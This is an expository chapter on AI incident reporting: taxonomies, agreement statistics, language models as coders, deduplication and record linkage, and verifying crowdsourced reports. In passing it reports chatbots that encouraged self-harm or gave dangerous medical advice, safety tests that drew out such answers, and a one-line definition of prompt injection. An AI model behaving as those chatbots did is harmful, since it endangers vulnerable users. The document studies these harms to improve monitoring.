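The time of the event is useful because it may let a developer identify a system version the customer has never heard of. Each party could add what it knows when it receives the record. But since the bank and the developer may be responsible for the harm, the record should show who supplied each field, and nobody should be able to overwrite the customer's description of what happened.

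### Sorting by cause and sorting by harm

AI incident databases use several classification schemes, or taxonomies, some based on the cause of an incident and others on the harm it did. The table shows how a coder might apply four of them to the incident in which software wrote a false drug claim into a patient's record. CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and the two MIT schemes come from the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks.

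| Scheme | Sorts by | What the coder records | The false drug claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) | Cause | The system's purpose, its technology and the technical failure | Medical transcription; a language model, probably; invented text, cause unknown |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Cause | Whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether it was intentional, and when it arose | AI; unintentional; after deployment |
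| CSET AI Harm Framework | Harm | Whether the harm was tangible, whether it has happened, and its type | Intangible, unless the patient received the wrong treatment |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Harm | One of seven domains and 24 subdomains | AI system safety, failures and limitations |

GMF's coders mark each label as "known" or "potential", which helps because outsiders can rarely be sure of the cause. Under CSET's instructions on the AI Incident Database, coders can answer "maybe" to some questions, including whether the incident involved AI.

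Harm categories should also last longer than technology-based ones. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a technology-based scheme written before the transformer (the design behind today's language models) would now put most incidents under "other". But harm labels are of limited help to an engineer, because "financial loss" could result from many different faults. A database can use both kinds of scheme, since they serve different purposes. For public reports, it makes sense to record the harm on arrival and leave the cause provisional until somebody has seen the logs.

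Labour limits how many incidents can be classified. By September 2024, 214 incidents in the AI Incident Database had labels from CSET's scheme, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Sidhu and colleagues report that none of the schemes the database hosts has in practice covered every incident.

### Language models as coders

A language model can label the whole database. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes the proof of concept that became the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which now applies the MIT taxonomies and a severity scale to every incident. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* defines the scale, which covers 13 types of harm, each with five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". The scale rates incidents one at a time, so it misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

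Researchers usually judge coders, human or machine, with a statistic called kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each label 10% of reports as self-harm, choosing at random. They will agree on 82% of the reports, mostly because both leave the label off. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For ordered scales such as severity, a weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

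The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts and eight language models classified the same ten incidents under five schemes. The experts' weighted kappa was only 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the risk tiers of the EU AI Act. They then discussed their differences and agreed on labels, which the team used to judge the models. Several models did at least as well as the human baseline on severity, cause and domain. On the EU tiers, four of the eight models scored below zero, which is worse than chance.

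The team asked one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, to read the models' reasoning and suggest clearer instructions. With five clarifications added, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human baseline on all five schemes. This result is encouraging, but the team developed and tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents. It plans a larger study with some incidents held back. The comparison also somewhat favoured the models, because the human baseline compared two experts' first attempts with each other, while the models were compared with a consensus, which should contain fewer slips.

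Other researchers have also found that models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) covers the labelling of how organisations responded to incidents, and measures the overlap between sets of labels from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). Two human annotators scored 0.66 with each other, while the model scored 0.76 with one and 0.81 with the other. These higher scores don't show that the model was right, because a model whose judgements fall between two people's can easily agree with each of them more than they agree with each other. Chance-corrected agreement between the two people fell to 0.17 on one subcategory, protections against conflicts of interest, and a better model cannot fix a category that people understand so differently.

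Better records and more practice seem to help coders agree. The coders for *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, the study of Microsoft's records, read engineers' discussions as well as the initial complaints, and reached kappas of 0.89 to 0.93 on symptoms, causes and fixes. Those were their best results over several rounds of labelling, so a coder working through a queue of new complaints would probably do worse.

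A larger test had far more uneven results. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, by Lambros and Wilson, three language models sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 categories of security risk or marked them as out of scope. *Precision*, the share of a category's labels that are correct, was 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads, but 13% for weaknesses in the numerical indexes that some AI systems search. The models confused those weaknesses with neighbouring categories such as poisoned data.

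Almost all the incidents came from software security databases. Another 342 came from the AIAAIC Repository, whose news summaries are closer to what a member of the public might write. None of the 323 direct checks of precision covered these incidents, so we know least about how well the models handle the kind of text a public reporting system would receive.

Lambros and Wilson also examined a baseline classifier that never answered "out of scope", so it assigned a category even to the roughly 38% of incidents in their hand-checked set that belonged to none. One of the newer models they tested recognized about half of these incidents as out of scope. The black photographs after Hurricane Sandy posed the same problem, because when a coder has no way to answer "none of these", the resulting labels look as good as any others.

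### What a few errors do to a category

Suppose a system receives 1,000 reports, of which 100 concern self-harm. A coder applies the self-harm label to 80% of those and wrongly applies it to 5% of the other 900.

| | Labelled self-harm | Not labelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really about self-harm | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| About something else | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The coder judged 935 of the 1,000 reports correctly (93.5%). Yet only 80 of the 125 reports labelled as self-harm (64%) are about self-harm, and the other 875 include 20 real cases. There are many false labels because nine times as many reports are about other things as about self-harm. If only ten of the 1,000 reports concerned self-harm, the same coder would label about 58 as self-harm, and only 14% of those labels would be correct.

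A single accuracy figure is a poor guide to performance on a rare category. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo labelled the remedies that followed AI incidents, such as apologies or compensation, with 87% accuracy. The test used 200 incidents, 20 for each category of remedy. A sample balanced this way cannot show how many incidents would be wrongly assigned to a rare category in ordinary use.

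An analyst who knows the error rates can correct the total. Multiplying the 125 labels by the precision, 0.64, gives the 80 correct ones, and dividing by the share of real cases caught, 0.80, gives the true figure of 100. Lambros and Wilson use a more elaborate version of this correction that also carries the uncertainty in the error rates through to the corrected total. But that total does not show which 20 people the coder missed, so it doesn't help someone trying to reach them.

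A second coder can remove most of the false labels. If one with the same error rates rechecks the 125 labeled reports and makes mistakes independently, about 66 will keep the label, and 97% of those will be right. But the system will then miss 36 real cases instead of 20. For self-harm, missing those extra cases is worse than reviewing more false labels, so it would be better to keep any report that either coder flags and have a person read it.

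The calculation also assumes that the two coders make different mistakes. The Haitian workers who misread "Response" made the same mistake, and two language models trained on similar text may do so too. The OECD's monitor has a related problem because it decides some labels by a vote among news articles. If two of three articles about an event describe a hazard, the monitor labels the event a hazard, even if one of those two was copied from the other.

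Disagreement still helps identify which records need a closer look. Chan and colleagues gave specialists 720 of the photographs on which volunteers had disagreed most. The specialists reached a clear majority on 81% of them, compared with 37% for the volunteers. Chan and colleagues recommend four to six non-expert judgements for each image, with experts for the difficult ones. In AI reporting, a nurse or a benefits adviser might review a disputed record, depending on the setting.

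A correct label does not show how much harm a record describes. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) replaced the loose category "self-harm" with a precise question: in how many conversations a year does a chatbot encourage, or fail to discourage, people in the United States who turn to it about suicidal thoughts or self-harm? A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found 12 matching records for 2025. Six described individual people, three were safety tests in which researchers had drawn out harmful answers, and three combined many cases, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The model estimated that the 12 records together covered between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. A record therefore needs a field for the number of cases it covers and another that separates tests from harm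 to real people.

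## Finding reports that describe the same incident

A reporting system will miscount how often something has happened if it cannot tell dozens of reports about a single event from one record that covers thousands of conversations. Linking related reports is usually called deduplication, an unfortunate term because it suggests throwing the extra copies away.

People use "duplicate" for three different relations between reports. Suppose again that transcription software has written a false drug claim into a patient's record.

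| Relation | Example | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| One message sent twice | The patient presses "submit" twice | Keep both, show staff one, and note the number of copies |
| Several witnesses of one event | The patient and the doctor each report the false entry | Attach both reports to one incident |
| Several events with one cause | A second patient, at another clinic, finds an invented statement by the same software | Open a second incident and link both incidents to the same flaw |

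Editors don't need to delete a report in any of these cases. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) reproduces two news articles from the AI Incident Database about a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse. One headline mentions 54 workers treated and the other mentions 24 sent to hospital. An editor who kept only the first headline would lose the number of people sent to hospital.

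Even an exact copy can be useful, since a steady stream of repeats suggests that nobody has fixed the problem. Analysts can also use repeat reports to estimate how many incidents nobody reported. But ten reports may all come from one person rather than ten independent witnesses. A system therefore needs separate counts of copies, reports and incidents.

### Rescue requests in Houston and Hatay

When Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston in August 2017, the city's emergency line received more than 56,000 calls in 15 hours, compared with about 8,000 on a normal day. Many people asked for help on Twitter instead. Zou, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Social Media for Emergency Rescue*, searched 47 million tweets about the storm for original English-language posts with a local postcode. Of the 3,062 posts they found and read, 1,667 asked for rescue and gave a full address.

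Those 1,667 requests contained only 1,031 different address texts. When the researchers converted the addresses to map coordinates, they found 832 different places, so about half of the requests repeated a location already on the list. Comparing address texts was enough to find 636 of the repeats. Comparing coordinates found the rest, where people had written the same address in different ways. Twitter had more repetition than this, because the search left out retweets.

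Reports from the same location may describe different emergencies. Two families in one block of flats can have the same coordinates, and if a dispatcher treats their reports as one, a boat sent for four people may not have room for eight. The same mistake hardly matters to a researcher who is mapping which neighbourhoods needed help.

A spokesperson for Harvey Rescue, one of the volunteer groups that passed requests to rescuers, expected duplicates and a few pranks but thought they were worth tolerating to reach people, according to BuzzFeed News' *Some Government Veterans From Katrina Are Crowdsourcing Rescue Requests From Harvey Victims*. The volunteers checked what they could by calling and texting the phone numbers in the tweets.

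Outdated requests made the duplicates worse, because once a boat had collected a family, any other copies of their request still listed them as needing rescue. YES! Magazine's *Hurricane Rescuers and Survivors Use Social Media to Call for Help* (2017) reports that nearly 8,000 people registered on one volunteer site, which checked off the names of those who had been rescued. *Social-Geographical Patterns of Rescue Requests During Hurricane Harvey* (Feng, Shao and Lin, 2022) describes a Red Cross map on which people could place a pin, colour it by urgency and remove it. Removing one pin does not remove a second pin that a cousin may have placed for the same house. If the system has linked the two requests to one incident, closing the incident closes both.

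Posts made on behalf of survivors were a large part of the duplicate-report problem after the earthquakes in Turkey and Syria in February 2023. Elci (2023), in *Turkey-Syria earthquakes*, reports that hundreds of thousands of calls for help appeared on social media, some from people under the rubble and others from people posting for them. Users also relayed calls from survivors who did not use Twitter or had no followers there. One phone call from a collapsed building could become several posts by different people in different words.

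Şeker (2023), in *Verifying reports of collapsed buildings from twitter aftermaths of earthquakes*, collected 46,011 tweets from the first 24 hours that contained the Turkish word for debris and the name of Hatay, the worst-hit province. Of these, 20,249 seemed to include an address. The method that had worked in Houston failed because no mapping service could reliably convert the addresses to coordinates. Some addresses gave only a district or the name of a building, and different neighbourhoods and streets shared the same names. Şeker therefore looked up the 100 most-shared reports by hand.

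Some of those reports pointed to the same or overlapping places, and many tweets were about a single housing complex, the Renaissance Residence. Şeker did not calculate a duplicate rate, and it is unclear what should count as a duplicate. Someone mapping collapsed buildings could treat all the reports about the complex as one event, but a rescue team would need to keep reports about different flats separate because they describe different people.

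CrisisFACTS, a series of research evaluations, tests whether software can condense large volumes of messages about a disaster. *DQNC2S* (2024) lists eight disasters for the 2022 round, each with about 25,000 to 180,000 texts, including tweets, Reddit posts and news. The software must produce a daily timeline that covers around 50 queries of interest to emergency responders. The evaluation measures redundancy, which is how much a summary repeats itself, and comprehensiveness, a form of *recall*, which is the share of what the software should have found that it did find.

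Both measures are necessary because a summary can avoid repetition by leaving things out. In the 2023 round, which covered ten disasters, the average comprehensiveness score was 7.83 out of 100, according to *Multi-Query Focused Disaster Summarization via Instruction-Based Prompting* (2024). The paper's best system, which used a Llama language model, scored 15.99. Wrongly treating different facts as repeats is only one possible reason for such low scores. But a responder who read only the summary would have missed most of what the evaluators considered important, which is another reason to keep the original reports available.

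### Comparing words

The simplest method is exact matching, which checks whether two texts are identical apart from capitals, punctuation and extra spaces. It is fast and almost never links unrelated reports, provided they are longer than a few words. It catches a report that a patient accidentally submitted twice, but misses a second version with even one word changed.

To catch near-copies, a system can break each text into overlapping sequences of words and measure how many the two texts share. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of sequences that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either:

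J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Take these three invented complaints:

- A: "The chatbot told my son to stop taking his medication"
- B: "The chatbot told my daughter to stop taking her medication"
- C: "An AI app advised our boy to come off his tablets"

A and B each contain eight three-word sequences and share three of them, such as "the chatbot told". Together they contain 13 different sequences, so their similarity is 3/13, or 0.23. A and C share none and score 0, although they could easily come from two parents of the same boy. A and B score higher even though they describe two different children, because the method is good at finding copied text but not at matching different witnesses' accounts of the same incident.

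Comparing every sequence in every pair of reports is slow. MinHash, which the computer scientist Andrei Broder devised in 1997 to find near-identical web pages, estimates their similarity quickly. A hash function turns each sequence into an effectively random number, and the system keeps only the smallest number for each text. Every sequence in the combined set has an equal chance of producing the smallest number. The two texts have the same minimum only if the sequence that produced it occurs in both, so the probability of a match equals their Jaccard similarity.

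With 200 different hash functions, each report becomes a list of 200 numbers, whatever its length. Complaints A and B would match at about 46 of the 200 positions. The system can then split each list into 40 groups of five numbers and compare two reports only if all five numbers match in at least one group. Two texts with a similarity of 0.8 will almost certainly pass this test, while A and B would have about a 3% chance.

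### Comparing meanings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding. The model has learned from many examples to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings, a and b, is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Embeddings should place complaints A and C much closer together, since "medication" and "tablets" mean nearly the same thing. They will probably also place A and B close together. So embeddings help match reports that word matching misses, but they are still likely to confuse two similar events.

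Russo and colleagues tested embeddings on the AI Incident Database, where editors decide by hand which incident a new report belongs to. After removing the "issues" from an October 2024 copy of the database, they had 3,805 reports linked to 815 incidents. They used 75% of the reports for training, 12.5% for choosing settings, and the remaining 475 for testing. For each test report, the software compared its title and text with the title and description of every incident, then ranked the incidents by similarity.

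| Method | Correct incident among the top three |
|---|---|
| BM25, a search formula based on shared words | 58.4% |
| BM25 with extra machine-written text | 70.4% |
| Cross-encoders, which read both texts together (two models) | 51.3% and 66.6% |
| Sentence embeddings (three models) | 97.4% to 98.2% |

Judging from its other scores, the best model ranked the correct incident first for 94% to 95% of the reports. With titles alone, the correct incident was in the top three for only 77.2%. Short reports did slightly better than long ones. In a separate experiment that added training reports in chronological order, the figure rose from 92.1% with 571 reports to 95.3% with 2,855, but dipped to 88.3% in between.

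I'd expect lower scores in daily use.

 

Every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the database, so the system had no option to label a report as a new incident. A live system has to decide first whether an incident is new, and this one would attach an entirely new kind of failure to whichever old incident looked most similar. Editors also wrote the incident descriptions using the reports, possibly including the test reports, whereas a new report has to match a description written before it arrived. News articles about one event also often share names and phrases that two patients' complaints would not.

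The method already looks useful as an aid to editors, though. Reading three suggestions takes much less time than searching hundreds of incidents, and the editor can reject all three. Russo and colleagues have not yet tested it in the editors' actual work.

### Weighing several fields at once

Russo and colleagues' software uses only text, not structured fields such as categories. Probabilistic record linkage compares structured fields instead. Census offices and hospitals use it to decide whether two records concern the same person. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, Canadian government statisticians, published its standard theory in 1969.

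For each field, the method asks how likely two reports are to agree if they describe the same incident, and how likely they are to agree by accident if they don't. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Suppose two reports agree on the product version, the day and the type of harm:

| Field | Chance of agreement, same incident | Chance of agreement, different incidents | Likelihood ratio |
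|---|---|---|---|
| Product version | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Day | 0.7 | 0.05 | 14 |
| Harm type | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| All three | 0.504 | 0.001 | 504 |

Agreement on all three fields is 504 times as likely if the reports describe the same incident. That sounds conclusive, but most pairs of reports have nothing to do with each other. If the odds before looking at the fields were 1 to 1,000, then:

odds of a match = 504 × 1/1,000 = 0.504

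probability of a match = 0.504 / (1 + 0.504) ≈ 0.34

When two reports agree on all three fields, the chance that they describe the same incident is only about one in three. Suppose we compare a new report with one true match and 1,000 unrelated reports. The true match has about a 50% chance of agreeing on all three fields, and on average one of the unrelated reports will also agree by accident.

Comparing another field can settle whether two reports match. If reports of the same incident name the same city 90% of the time and unrelated reports do so 1% of the time, agreement on the city multiplies the odds of a match by 90 and raises the probability to about 98%. Disagreement lowers the odds. If the two original reports had disagreed on harm type, the ratio for that field would have been 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and the probability of a match would have fallen to about 3%. A blank field should leave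 the odds unchanged, because a patient who doesn't know the product version hasn't contradicted the other report.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that chance agreements on different fields are independent. AI incidents can easily violate this assumption. If a developer releases a faulty version on a Monday, many strangers will report the same version, day and harm for different events. The calculation would then overstate the chance that two of these reports describe the same incident, although both may well result from the same flaw.

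Fellegi and Sunter proposed two cut-offs instead of one for deciding whether records match. The system links pairs of reports above the upper cut-off, leaves pairs below the lower one unlinked, and sends the rest to a person for review. A pair with a one-in-three chance of describing the same incident would normally go to the reviewer.

### From pairs to groups

Ten thousand reports form almost 50 million pairs. *Blocking* reduces the number by comparing only reports that share some basic feature, such as the same developer and week. With 200 equal blocks, the system would compare 245,000 pairs, about 0.5% of the total. But it would never compare two reports in different blocks. The report from the patient who cannot name the software would not be in the same block as the report from the doctor who can, so a system should make a second pass with a different feature, perhaps the clinic.

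The next step, *clustering*, turns linked pairs into groups. The obvious rule puts two reports in the same group whenever a chain of links connects them, which means one vague report can join two unrelated incidents. For example, a complaint that reads only "the AI at my doctor's made something up" might resemble both a report from a clinic in Perth and another from a clinic in Leeds, and the rule would then group all three. A stricter rule admits a report only if it resembles most of the reports already in the group. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation compares one report with one incident at a time and does not use the relations among a group of reports.

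### How the AI Incident Database draws the line

The AI Incident Database's editors group reports by judgement. Atherton and McGregor tell them to search the existing records for the companies, systems, places and distinctive phrases in a new source, and then to choose among four outcomes:

1. If the source concerns an event already on file, attach it to that incident as another report.
2. If it concerns a separate event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm, consider recording a variant.
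3. If the actors, system, mechanism, setting or harm differ in an important way, create a new incident, with a link to the related one where useful.
4. If there is no qualifying event, file the source as an issue or leave it out.

A lawsuit, recall or apology does not normally count as a new incident. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the regulator's notice belongs with the original event. When editors are unsure whether a report describes a new incident, they should keep it and ask for a review instead of guessing. Fellegi and Sunter's method similarly sends uncertain matches to human review.

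If nobody knows which system was involved in one of the events, Atherton and McGregor consider a "related incident" link safer than recording a variant. The system will often be unknown in complaints from the public. The AI Incident Database lists the false drug claim as Incident 1695. If a second patient suffered the same kind of error, editors could record a variant only if they knew that both clinics used the same software.

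*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* proposed numbering each variant so that people could cite it. The second patient's case might be AIID:1695.1, where the prefix shows which database issued the number. Other databases could use the same format with their own prefixes, which would help people trace a case from one database to another.

Editors may still give a repeat its own incident number if treating it as a variant would hide a distinct place, actor or official response. They can also create separate records for a campaign and for one event within it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* mentions separate records for long-running Russian disinformation campaigns and for a single deepfake aimed at Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. Atherton and McGregor warn against creating a record for every post or target in such a campaign.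 The number of incidents in the database therefore depends partly on what editors think readers will want to look up.

### One failure or a million

When one model gives the same harmful answer to a million users, it is unclear whether to count one incident or a million. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the open problems of incident governance, along with how to decide when an incident begins and ends.

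The reasons for counting repeated failures as one incident are mostly practical. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* gives the hypothetical example of a facial recognition system at a checkpoint that repeatedly misidentifies people. Writing up and classifying each misidentification would soon overwhelm the editors and teach them little, because the same system fails in the same way each time. A single fix might also prevent all the misidentifications.

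But each person stopped at the checkpoint has suffered a separate harm and may deserve a separate remedy. Counting them all as one incident also makes a product that harmed a million people look no worse than one that harmed a single person. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families, *Lessons for Editors* describes a tension between recording one umbrella event and recording a separate incident for each family. The scandal is also hard to date, because it is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, and the harm continued as families fell into debt and lost children to foster care.

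The choice of unit can change not only the total but also the apparent trend. The figures that Mengesha and colleagues gathered on chatbots and self-harm in the United States rise at very different rates:

| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left after removing duplicates and composite stories | 1 | 3 |
| Matching records in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
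| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |

Entries in the OECD's monitor rose almost tenfold, while the estimated number of conversations rose by about 70%. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures for its own users to other companies' chatbots. Even so, counting the 77 entries as 77 victims would overstate the number of known cases, but treating the three known cases as the full extent of the problem would be a much larger error.

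A record can count the same problem in several units. A single flaw might produce a million harmful conversations, 400 complaints and one database entry. An engineer deciding what to repair needs the number of flaws, while a regulator assessing the damage needs the number of people harmed. The number of conversations will usually be an estimate, and the record should include who made it and how.

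*Lessons for Editors* discusses recommendation systems that may amplify misinformation or deepen inequality across a whole society without identifiably injuring any one person. Asking how many incidents occurred does not help much here, because there are no individual events to count. Surveys are a better way to study these harms than public reports.

### Wrong merges and wrong splits

A system can wrongly merge two incidents into one or wrongly split one incident into two. The usual scores, precision and recall over pairs of reports, can make these mistakes look equally bad. Ten reports of one incident form 45 pairs. If a system splits them into two groups of five, it keeps only 20 of those pairs, so its recall is 44% and its precision is 100%. If it merges two incidents with five reports each, its precision is 44% and its recall is 100%.

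For a rescue team, a wrong merge is much worse than a wrong split. A wrong split sends a second boat to an empty house. If two families' requests are wrongly merged, the team collects one family, closes the request and leaves the neighbours on the roof. This is why it made sense for Harvey Rescue to tolerate duplicates.

How readily a system should merge AI incident reports depends on how people handle them afterward. If the system keeps ten complaints about the same flaw separate, they may reach ten different people who each take theirs for a one-off, and the pattern can go unnoticed. But if it merges two cases in which chatbots gave dangerous medical advice for different reasons, both may be closed after only one flaw is fixed.

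Suppose a wrong merge does damage M and a wrong split does damage S. Merging is worthwhile only if the probability of a true match is greater than M / (M + S). If a wrong merge does four times as much damage as a wrong split, the system should merge only when that probability is above 80%. The pair in the worked example has a one-in-three chance of being a true match. Merging it would be worthwhile only if a wrong split did at least about twice as much damage as a wrong merge, which seems unlikely for complaints of serious harm.

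Wrong merges also do less harm if the system makes them easy to undo. The AI Incident Database has a tool for merging the records of companies, people and other entities, but editors cannot reverse a merge through the ordinary interface. Atherton and McGregor tell editors who suspect a bad merge to stop and preserve the affected records, because an improvised repair can make the damage worse. Linking reports instead of merging them avoids most of this trouble. If each report keeps its own text and status, and the system records who linked it and why, an editor can later separate two patients' complaints without asking either patient to report again.

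## Checking whether a report is true

Linking two patients' complaints to one incident doesn't establish that anything went wrong. *Verification* means gathering evidence on whether a report is true. Crisis mappers mostly had to do this remotely, with a phone and a web browser.

### Calling back and comparing sources

In Kenya in early 2008, Ushahidi's staff called or emailed the people who had sent reports, where they could. They compared anonymous reports with other sources, such as the mainstream press. Okolloh recalls that if a report seemed credible but nobody could confirm it, they posted it marked as unverified. They left out anything that looked plainly false or inflammatory. The site existed to record what a self-censoring press left out, so the lack of a news story was poor evidence that nothing had happened.

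The team behind the Haiti crisis map used similar methods two years later, according to CJR's *The Challenge of Verifying Crowdsourced Information* (2010). They often phoned the numbers that text messages had come from. For tweets, they checked whether people in Haiti followed the account, whether it shared its location and whether sources they already trusted had repeated the message. They preferred to map doubtful reports and tag them "not verified", since several weak reports from one area might support each other. Mission 4636's web form, by contrast, had no step for checking the claim, so that judgement fell largely to the responders.

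A guide that Ushahidi wrote for people running their own maps listed grounds for marking a report "verified". They included:

- two text messages about the incident from different phone numbers
- a photo or video of it
- a conversation between an administrator and someone on the ground
- direct contact with a reporter who was a trained monitor or had a record of credible reports

Matching reports from two phone numbers are weak confirmation, because one person can own two phones. U-Shahid, an Egyptian project that monitored the 2010 parliamentary elections, did not let two texts from unknown senders verify each other, according to Meier's *Verifying Crowdsourced Social Media Reports for Live Crisis Mapping*. Staff asked witnesses whether they had seen the event or only heard about it, and asked an election monitor to confirm it if one was nearby.

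A hoax in Chile shows why the Egyptian rule made sense. *Can Ushahidi Rely on Crowdsourced Verifications?* (Ford, 2011) recounts that after the 2010 earthquake, a map team received a message from someone claiming to be buried under rubble at an address in Santiago. The sender added "My phone doesnt work", which ruled out calling back. A few hours later, a similar plea arrived through Twitter and seemed to corroborate the first. Police went out twice before they realised that the earthquake had not affected the area and that the couple living at the address were well. Both reports were false, and the Twitter user was impersonating a journalist from Dallas.

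Other groups put more effort into checking the account behind a report. The Standby Volunteer Task Force, a network of about 700 trained online mappers, looked at how long an account had existed, who followed it and when it posted, which can suggest a time zone. It then looked for witnesses who had no connection to each other. A long history is only weak evidence that an account is genuine. Meier mentions the blog "A Gay Girl in Damascus", whose author was supposedly abducted by Syrian forces but was in fact a 40-year-old American. The journalist Andy Carvin had noticed that none of the reports of the abduction seemed to come from journalists who had met or interviewed the blogger.

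### Could the crowd do the checking?

Okolloh hoped that, with enough reports, the truth would emerge and outweigh false reports. In an encouraging early case, someone posted that violence had broken out in Garissa, a town in north-east Kenya, and within hours several other sources wrote in to say that there was none.

By 2011, people at Ushahidi were debating how reports should be verified. Anyone could send a report, but only administrators could mark one as verified. Ford, then the organisation's ethnographer, considered letting strangers add context, vote on a report's status or attach their own tags, and ranking reports by the senders' past records. But a vote needs many well-informed people, and a political group could pack it with supporters. Past records don't help when most people are reporting for the first time. Ford concluded that no algorithm would entirely solve the problem,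 because it was partly social.

Patrick Meier, who had by then left Ushahidi, was more hopeful about crowds. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Verification of crowd-sourced information* (2013), also by Ford, describes his project Verily, which aimed to collect evidence about a disaster in minutes. Verily drew on a contest in which a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology located ten weather balloons across the United States in under nine hours by paying the finders and the people who had recruited them. Ford questioned whether enough people used social media in most of the countries that needed aid. Most Ushahidi maps handled little data, and many teams still had to phone somebody near the event.

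A crowd checked reports well in Kyrgyzstan during the ethnic violence of 2010. About 2,000 people joined a Skype chat within two hours, each invited by someone who could vouch for them. They checked rumours by asking around until one of them reached somebody who could know, rather than by voting on what sounded plausible. When a rumour spread of an attack across the border, one member phoned a contact in the army unit guarding the crossing, who confirmed that there was no attack. When texts claimed that someone had poisoned the humanitarian aid, another member asked a contact at a phone company and learned that the senders were not where they claimed to be.

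Una Hakika ("Are you sure?") is a service in Kenya's Tana Delta that checks rumours. Residents report a rumour anonymously, local staff investigate it, and the service replies with what they found, according to ReliefWeb.

Relying on the public to contradict false reports works poorly for AI. People in Garissa could look outside and see that the streets were calm, but nobody else sees a chatbot give one person dangerous advice in a private conversation. Strangers can ask the chatbot the same question, but a harmless answer is much weaker evidence against the report than calm streets were in Garissa.

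### What "verified" meant in Kenya's elections

Uchaguzi, Swahili for "election", is a series of maps that Ushahidi and its partners ran for Kenyan votes. For the 2010 referendum, they planned to use information from trained monitors to verify reports from the public, according to Knight Foundation's *Uchaguzi* (2012). The 550 monitors, a partner organisation and the public sent more than 2,500 messages, which became over 1,500 reports. At least 149 of those reports led to some action.

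WAN-IFRA, an association of news publishers, counted 4,964 contributions by 18 March 2013, two weeks after the general election, of which 2,699 (54%) were verified. Sambuli, Crandall and colleagues (2013) explain in *The 3 Vs Crowdsourcing Framework for Elections* that monitors on the ground did much of the checking.

The 46% could include reports that nobody had checked, so these figures don't show that 54% of reports were true and 46% false. Some maps also labelled reports as verified based on who had sent them. In Ukraine, the organisers of a similar election map automatically tagged all reports from monitors and specially trained journalists as verified, while 16 administrators vetted the public's messages, according to *Monitoring and Verifying During the Ukrainian Parliamentary Election*. Recruiting more monitors can raise such a map's verification rate even if nobody checks any more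 claims.

The figures for 2022 are harder to interpret. GIGA Focus Africa's *Paper Ballots with Digital Transparency* (2022) credits Ushahidi with verifying more than 11,000 reports. *Uchaguzi-2022* (Mondini, Kotonya and colleagues, 2024) counts 14,169 text reports that volunteers categorised and about 86,000 more that they never reached for lack of resources. The volunteers filed 9,441 of the categorised reports as opinions, leaving 4,728 others. Even with the roughly 1,600 questionnaires that the dataset omits, there were far fewer than 11,000 factual reports to verify. "Verified" here probably meant that somebody had reviewed a post and cleared it for publication.

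The volunteers also found it hard to tell opinions from factual reports. When an expert relabelled 500 reports, the expert and the volunteers agreed on the topic only about half the time, and in around half of the disagreements the expert called the report an opinion. One voter had accused the head of the electoral commission of preparing to annul the result. A volunteer filed this under counting irregularities, although the voter had described no irregularity. Staff who receive complaints about AI will face the same problem when they have to separate opinions such as "this chatbot is dangerous" from claims that someone can check, such as "on Tuesday it told my son to stop taking his medication".

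### Rumours on Twitter, and what has changed since

Three studies from this period tested whether the way people discuss a claim online shows whether it is true. Mendoza, Poblete and Castillo (2010), in *Twitter Under Crisis*, chose seven true stories and seven false rumours from the aftermath of the Chilean earthquake and sorted the tweets about each. About 95% of the tweets about the true stories affirmed them, and 0.3% denied them. About half of the tweets about the false rumours denied them.

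The same three researchers then tried to automate the judgement in *Information Credibility on Twitter* (2011). They trained a classifier on features such as the tweets' wording, users' histories, links to outside sources and retweet patterns. It separated credible from doubtful news topics with precision and recall between 70% and 80%. But paid raters had labelled the topics by reading the tweets and judging how credible they seemed, so the classifier learned to predict what people would believe, which could include a well-written hoax.

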